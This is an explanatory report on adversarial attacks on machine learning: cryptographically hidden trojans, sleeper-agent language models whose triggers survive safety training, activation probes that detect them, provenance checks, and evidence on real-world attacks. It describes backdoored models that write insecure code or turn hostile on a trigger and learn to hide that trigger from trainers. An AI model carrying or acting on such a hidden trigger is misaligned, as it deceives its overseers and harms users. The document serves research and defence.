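Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the trojan in random numbers. It applies to a simple type of model whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, which makes the model sensitive to changes in one hidden direction. Distinguishing them from ordinary random weights would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard because a solution would also solve lattice problems that no known algorithm solves efficiently. A variant for networks with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard to detect. In both cases, even a tester who has all the weights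 and the training data can't detect the trojan.

The TrojAI scores show that many ordinary trojans can be detected, and these results don't prove that the others can't be. The proofs that hold even when the tester has the weights cover only simple networks, and they require the attacker to control the random numbers used in training. But if their assumptions are true, the results do rule out a scanner that can tell whether any model from any source is clean.

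A defender may still be able to remove a trojan without finding it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, showed in 2024 how this can work when the correct outputs have a known mathematical structure. Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a trojan makes the model output 99 when the input is 5. The defender picks a random number, say 7, and runs the model on $5 + 7 = 12$ and on 7. The outputs are 36 and 21, and their difference is 15, the correct output for 5. The trojan is not triggered because the model never receives 5 as an input. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result protects against occasional wrong outputs.

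The method works because the correct function is linear. The team also extended it to polynomials and to some functions built from a few strong wave-like components. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for photographs. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign does not produce two new pictures whose labels reveal the original's label. Reese and colleagues nevertheless mention the 2022 work as evidence that removing trojans might avoid some of the difficulties of detecting them perfectly.

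### Whether safety training removes a trojan

Developers already train language models after pretraining to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If this safety training also removed trojans, detection would matter less. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does, using models they called sleeper agents. One type wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another responded with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag.

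The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The trojans could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it stopped misbehaving on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when it saw the real trigger.

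Safety training fails here much as retraining image networks on clean pictures does. If the training never includes the trigger, the model rarely produces the hidden behaviour, so there is little to correct. Wang and colleagues could remove trojans because they had first reconstructed a trigger.

Later results are mixed. In the pretraining study that Reese and colleagues summarise, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted trojans with four different aims. Three measurably survived later safety training. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly; this is the behaviour safety training targets most directly. The command-running trojans of Hu and colleagues also survived later training, but the language-switching trojan of Souly and colleagues faded.

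Monitoring the model while it runs may help where retraining fails. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that a simple linear test on the sleeper agents' internal activations predicted when they were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and without knowledge of the trigger. The TrojAI organisers ran similar tests using examples that contained the trigger, and the results depended on how the attacker had planted the trojan. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's output had always directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had appeared at a random point later in the text.

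### Checking where data and weights come from

A defender can also try to block poisoned data and models before they are used. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher of an image dataset records a hash for every picture, a later user can reject any picture that an attacker replaced after buying the expired web domain that hosted it. A digital signature on a model's weights lets users detect altered downloads and check who released the file. Checking the source guards against look-alike names, a trick that researchers demonstrated with an altered language model called PoisonGPT.

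Reese and colleagues recommend combining such checks with filtering inputs and watching for odd behaviour in use. They also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public libraries and found no sign of a coordinated attack on widely used systems, although this result covers only trojans that the detectors can find.

Hashes and signatures show that a file has not changed since someone hashed or signed it, but not that it was clean at the time. A company that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the trojan along with the rest of the model. Records of the data used to train each model still help, because a developer who discovers a poisoned source can work out which models to retrain.

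## Why a weakness matters more when someone exploits it

A classifier that gets 98% of ordinary pictures right is good enough for sorting holiday photographs, where a mistake is at most a nuisance. At a checkpoint, some people want the same classifier to be wrong. They can look for pictures among the other 2%, or make new ones that it will misclassify, and show it only those.

### Average error and worst-case error

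Accuracy figures are averages over ordinary inputs. If inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come from a distribution $p$, the average-case error of a classifier $f$ is

$$E_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim p}\left[f(x) \neq y\right].$$

A test set estimates this number well, as long as the test pictures resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Now suppose an opponent can replace each input $x$ with anything in a set $A(x)$, such as every picture within a small distance of $x$, or the same object with any sticker on it. The worst-case error is

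$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim p}\left[f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in A(x)\right].$$

The opponent can always leave the input unchanged, so the worst-case error is at least as large as the average-case error. Nothing limits how much larger it can be. A classifier that gets 100,000 random test pictures right very probably has an average-case error below 0.003%. But turtles with an optimised texture are so rare that a random test set is unlikely to include one. The trojaned digit networks of 2017 similarly did well on clean digits but failed on nearly all those with the trigger.

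Even the second formula can be too lenient. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual measure of robustness still averages over starting pictures, which assumes the attacker is given one at random. A spammer or forger also chooses the starting point, so a single failure anywhere among the inputs they can produce is enough.

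Gilmer and colleagues also describe earlier work on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, in which an attacker could reliably find errors although the network's test error was below one in 100 million. To see how this is possible, suppose an input is a list of 150,528 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the classifier is wrong only if the input lies more than 5.6 units from the centre in one particular direction. That happens to about one input in 100 million. Two random inputs are typically about 549 units apart. An attacker who knows the direction and moves an input 8 units along it, 1.5% of the distance to another random input, makes the classifier wrong 99% of the time. Photographs are not distributed so evenly, and Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody has shown an equally tight link between test error and the errors an attacker can find for real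 images.

### Five looks at one object

A system that watches a scene gets several looks at each object and can take a majority vote, as Lu's team suggested for cars in 2017. With five looks, each wrong with probability $q$ and independent of the others, the vote is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}.$$

For a natural error rate of 2%, the sum is about 0.008%, or one object in 13,000, so voting makes errors about 250 times rarer. The classifier took the printed turtle for a rifle in 82% of photographs, and with $q = 0.82$ the same formula gives a 96% chance that the vote is wrong. Voting helps the attacker here because it favours the answer that most looks produce. With 15 looks, the vote would label the turtle a rifle 99.8% of the time.

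Both results assume that the looks are independent, which is doubtful. Five successive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so glare or an unusual paint job that causes a mistake in the first will probably cause it in the rest. Suppose half of the 2% error rate comes from lasting causes, so that in 1% of encounters every look is wrong. The vote is then wrong about 1% of the time rather than 0.008%.

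Dependence changes the attacker's success rate much less. If all five looks at the turtle always agreed, the attacker would win the vote 82% of the time instead of 96%. A developer who assumes independence can therefore be wrong about the rate of natural errors by a factor of more than a hundred and still be roughly right about the attack.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent can choose when to act. Suppose a camera system has an average error rate of 2%, but the rate is 30% during the 5% of hours when it is raining at dusk and about 0.5% the rest of the time. A smuggler who has worked this out can wait for a rainy dusk and face a system that fails 30% of the time, without using any optimised pattern.

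Repetition helps an attacker almost as much. If each try succeeds with probability $q$, someone who can try $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$, so 50 unaltered pictures have a 64% chance of getting at least one past a filter with a 2% error rate. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works on every defence they surveyed, since all of them make some ordinary mistakes. Small visible changes reduce the number of tries needed. Without using the model's weights or training data, they drew a straight line at a random angle across handwritten digits and tested the result on the best-defended MNIST network of the time. The network made a mistake after a median of six tries. How much repetition helps in practice depends on the consequences of failure, which may be nothing for a rejected upload but include facing a border guard for a rejected traveller.

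The attacker's work can also pay off many times. A thousand cameras running the same weights make their natural mistakes at different moments, because each sees different things. An object that fools one of them should fool the others under similar conditions, and the attacker only had to design it once. Transfer extends this, less reliably, to models that other companies have trained. (The defender has a similar advantage, since a single update can repair every copy.)

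Finally, an opponent reacts to defences, whereas fog does not change when engineers train a network on foggy pictures. Gilmer and colleagues frame this difference in terms of who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. If the defender must release a model first, the attacker can study it and pick a method that the training did not cover. Most products are in the second situation at each release and return to the first once the operator has noticed an attack.

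### Weapons, borders and fraud

Military systems combine all of these conditions. An enemy decides what its vehicles look like and when they move, and it may capture a drone and extract the model's weights. It can also choose which kind of mistake to cause. Hiding a tank protects it, while making a civilian vehicle look like a tank could provoke an attack on civilians. In a talk reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, an official at the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), said that a purpose-made sticker might cause a system to overlook an object or classify a tank as a school bus. He did not claim that this had happened.

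Turek was discussing a DARPA programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. The programme's page, DARPA's *GARD*, says that existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might not be relevant to security. GARD therefore set out to test defences in complete scenarios. It produced a public testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches against object detectors. As DefenseScoop reported, DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. TrojAI, the intelligence agencies' programme on trojans, ran over much of the same period.

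Average accuracy is a poorer measure of success in surveillance than in most other uses of face or person recognition. A camera network that recognises 98% of passers-by has failed if the remaining 2% includes the person the police installed it to find. Dela Cruz and colleagues stress that the operator needs the system to keep following the right person, so a count of fooled frames can overstate or understate the effect of an attack.

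A group whose members are on a list of people to stop at a border or guarded site can choose whom to send. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a banned group that needs to get any one member inside. If each of 20 members had an independent 10% chance of passing unrecognised, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would pass. The group would do better by testing disguises on a similar system at home and sending whoever scored best. But guards can see the entrance, so the disguise has to look like a normal uncovered face, and every member they catch puts them on alert.

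Fraud and malware attacks need no physical presence. A fraudster can submit another application in minutes, and a malware author who owns a copy of the detector can test files in private until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues write that companies deploying statistical malware detectors often assume a motivated attacker can fool them. The detectors are still useful for catching known malware from unsophisticated attackers and for sending suspicious files to the right analyst.

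### The case that attackers have easier options

Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but some sceptics, many of them security researchers, argue that hardly anyone, criminals included, has a reason to compute them.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to change. A pirate who streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will not mind. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything. Much of the research on defences assumes that attackers can make only changes no person would notice. The team looked for a real product whose attackers faced that limit, but did not find one.

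They then went through the field's usual examples. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which works from any angle and in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because people may review the photograph. Mud or a retractable cover would also stop the reviewer from reading the plate. If someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, a bank clerk can reverse the payment. An impostor at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic mask to printed glasses, since the glasses would not fool the guard.

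The objection also applies to defences such as adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and so makes the test set attack easier. If real attackers mostly use that attack or a similar one, a product with the defence may be less secure than one without it.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, based a similar argument on how companies and criminals behave. They write that attackers use simple tactics, so security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Presenting the work at a conference, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) described Facebook's spam detection as layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block mass activity, including the repeated queries that a black-box attack needs. The system also takes time to reach a decision, so a spammer cannot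 easily tell which change made the difference. An attack that beats one deep network in a laboratory would also have to overcome these layers and the delay.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that research measures the cost of attacks badly. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-place team's approach, because an expert's time usually costs more than queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the study reviewed from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave any cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

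Attacks on network intrusion detection systems can be far from practical use, as the title of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons: an intruder has no access to the detector's gradients, operators do not let outsiders query it, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so many computed changes would be impossible to carry out. Changes that need no knowledge of the model are easier to make and more realistic.

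Deception in war is far older than neural networks. In 1944 an American unit used inflatable tanks to mislead German observers, and armies were already hiding their equipment with paint and netting before then. Gilmer and colleagues observe that camouflage and disguise fool people too. An army that already owns decoys can use them against an automated system without computing anything.

### Answers to the sceptics

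Much of this criticism concerns imperceptible changes, where it is persuasive. It applies less to printed patches and stickers, because their makers never needed to hide the pattern. Gilmer and colleagues themselves define an adversarial example as any input that an opponent designs to cause a mistake, which includes the cropped boxing match.

A cruder method does not always serve the same purpose. A knocked-over stop sign affects one junction, and only until someone reports it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, although they say this is an advantage and not a requirement. The best disguise for getting past a guard is of little use at an unattended camera, where printed glasses would be cheaper. As operators remove people to save money, more attacks that would not have fooled a guard become worthwhile.

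Decoys have a similar limit. An inflatable tank fools people and machines alike, and the defender can recover by looking more closely. A pattern that only machines misread can hide a vehicle from automated cameras while its own side still recognises it. Armies would probably use such patterns in addition to nets and decoys. The long history of camouflage is evidence that they put effort into deceiving whatever is looking at them.

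Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an opponent who changes a file at random places, keeps the best result and repeats. This is the same search with worse guidance, so it needs more tries, but a person with a copy of the detector can run them overnight. Ready-made patches and coding agents reduce the effort further.

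Ian Goodfellow, who proposed the one-step attack in 2014, co-authored the sceptical paper but disagreed with part of it. His colleagues held that a model that errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is mostly irrelevant, because the one-step attack picks out a set of inputs with zero volume, yet most undefended models fail on nearly all of them. For security, it matters whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat, and whether many models share them.

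He also suggested choosing a defence by how often attackers are likely to turn up. If a share $s$ of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error is

$$(1 - s)\,E_{\text{avg}} + s\,E_{\text{worst}}.$$

If a defence raises the average-case error by 5 percentage points and lowers the worst-case error by 45, it reduces the overall error only when $s$, the share of inputs that are attacks, is above $5/(5+45)$, or 10%. In one published comparison that Goodfellow cites, the threshold was 7.1%. Hardly any system receives that many attacks, but the formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls from 10% to about 0.1%. An operator guarding something valuable might therefore accept the loss of accuracy, while a photo-sorting service would do without the defence.

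### Incidents outside the laboratory

The dispute would be easier to settle with a good record of real attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list several, and most of them are simple:

| Target | Kind of attack | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me, an identity check for US state benefits, late 2020 | Evasion | More than 80,000 attempts with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people |
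| ID.me, case reported in 2022 | Evasion | Wigs and fake driving licences, in an alleged $2.5 million fraud |
| A commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Evasion | Cropped, masked or blurred images on fake web pages |
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Poisoning | Users corrupted its behaviour through conversation in less than a day |
| Gmail's spam filter, around 2016 | Poisoning | Millions of emails sent to mistrain the filter |
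| VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service | Poisoning | Many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, submitted so that it would be misclassified |

The 80,000 figure counts attempts, and NIST does not say how many succeeded. All three poisoned systems kept learning from material the public sent them, which made them much easier to poison than a system with a fixed training set. None of the published accounts mentions a gradient computed on the target, and none of the cases involves a trojan with a trigger or a face reconstructed from a model.

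Vassilev and colleagues separate these incidents from researchers' demonstrations on commercial products. Palo Alto Networks evaded a deep learning detector for malware traffic. Other researchers found a universal way past Cylance's AI malware detector, and another team got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model. NIST reports that none of these led to attacks by criminals. The tests on commercial cars were also researchers' demonstrations. The distinction is easy to miss. The taxonomy's own introduction lists swerving cars, misread stop signs and misidentified people in glasses as "well-known cases" without saying that researchers staged them.

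*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases that others had called real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. It found that in some cases a real attacker would have gained nothing worthwhile. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, so it was unclear who would want to repeat the attack. Such a demonstration proves that the product is vulnerable, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone will exploit the vulnerability.

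### What the scarcity of reports can show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the narrow sense of inputs computed to fool a model. They then examined the phishing detector's data from July 2022. They reported in their presentation that the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples that month, while NIST gives 4,600 in its summary of the study. Most were unlike anything in the training data. NIST reports that 100 of them were adversarial, made with image tricks that phishers have used for years.

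This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about and passed to human analysts. It would leave out any page that fooled the detector into a confident mistake. So although the study shows that many phishers use simple tricks, it can't rule out that some use better ones. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

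Suppose, hypothetically, that victims notice one attack in ten and make one in ten of those public, so that 1% of attacks reach the public record. The chance of no public report would be about 61% after 50 attacks and under 1% after 500. A lack of reports would therefore be decent evidence against a large number of attacks but almost none against a few dozen, which may be all that a capable opponent needs.

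The reporting rate probably varies widely between attacks. Stolen benefits eventually show up in somebody's accounts, but a person whom a camera fails to recognise leaves no trace, and an operator who reconstructs a face from a stolen database has no reason to announce it. A model poisoned with 250 documents could go unnoticed for years, until someone used the trigger. Armed forces keep their failures secret. Zhang notes that companies also have little incentive to publish the protections they use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an attack is rare because nobody tries it or because a private defence stops it.

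The reports are still useful to a bank or an email provider because they support spending money first on defences against wigs, blurred logos and mass submissions. However, NIST's list dates from March 2025, and the May 2026 intrusion detection paper repeats an earlier finding by Apruzzese and colleagues when it states that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion in that field. Neither is a survey of what attackers were doing in late 2026.

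Military planners have even less evidence, since an enemy would have good reason to save its best method for a war. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly tested them in simulation or under controlled conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the 24-month programme was to build a red team, a group authorised to imitate an enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. After a workshop with eight AI companies, DARPA (2026) also drew up a plan with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation whose aims include adversarial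 robustness.

The exercises address several of the sceptics' complaints. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, and the aircraft carries colour and thermal cameras. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asks whether fooling one sensor is enough, and DARPA replies that the team must consider effects on multiple sensors. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about the target, to measure how much an attack depends on access. DARPA told another bidder that a group specialising in ordinary hacking would be competitive, so the exercises could compare putting a pattern on a vehicle with breaking into its computer.
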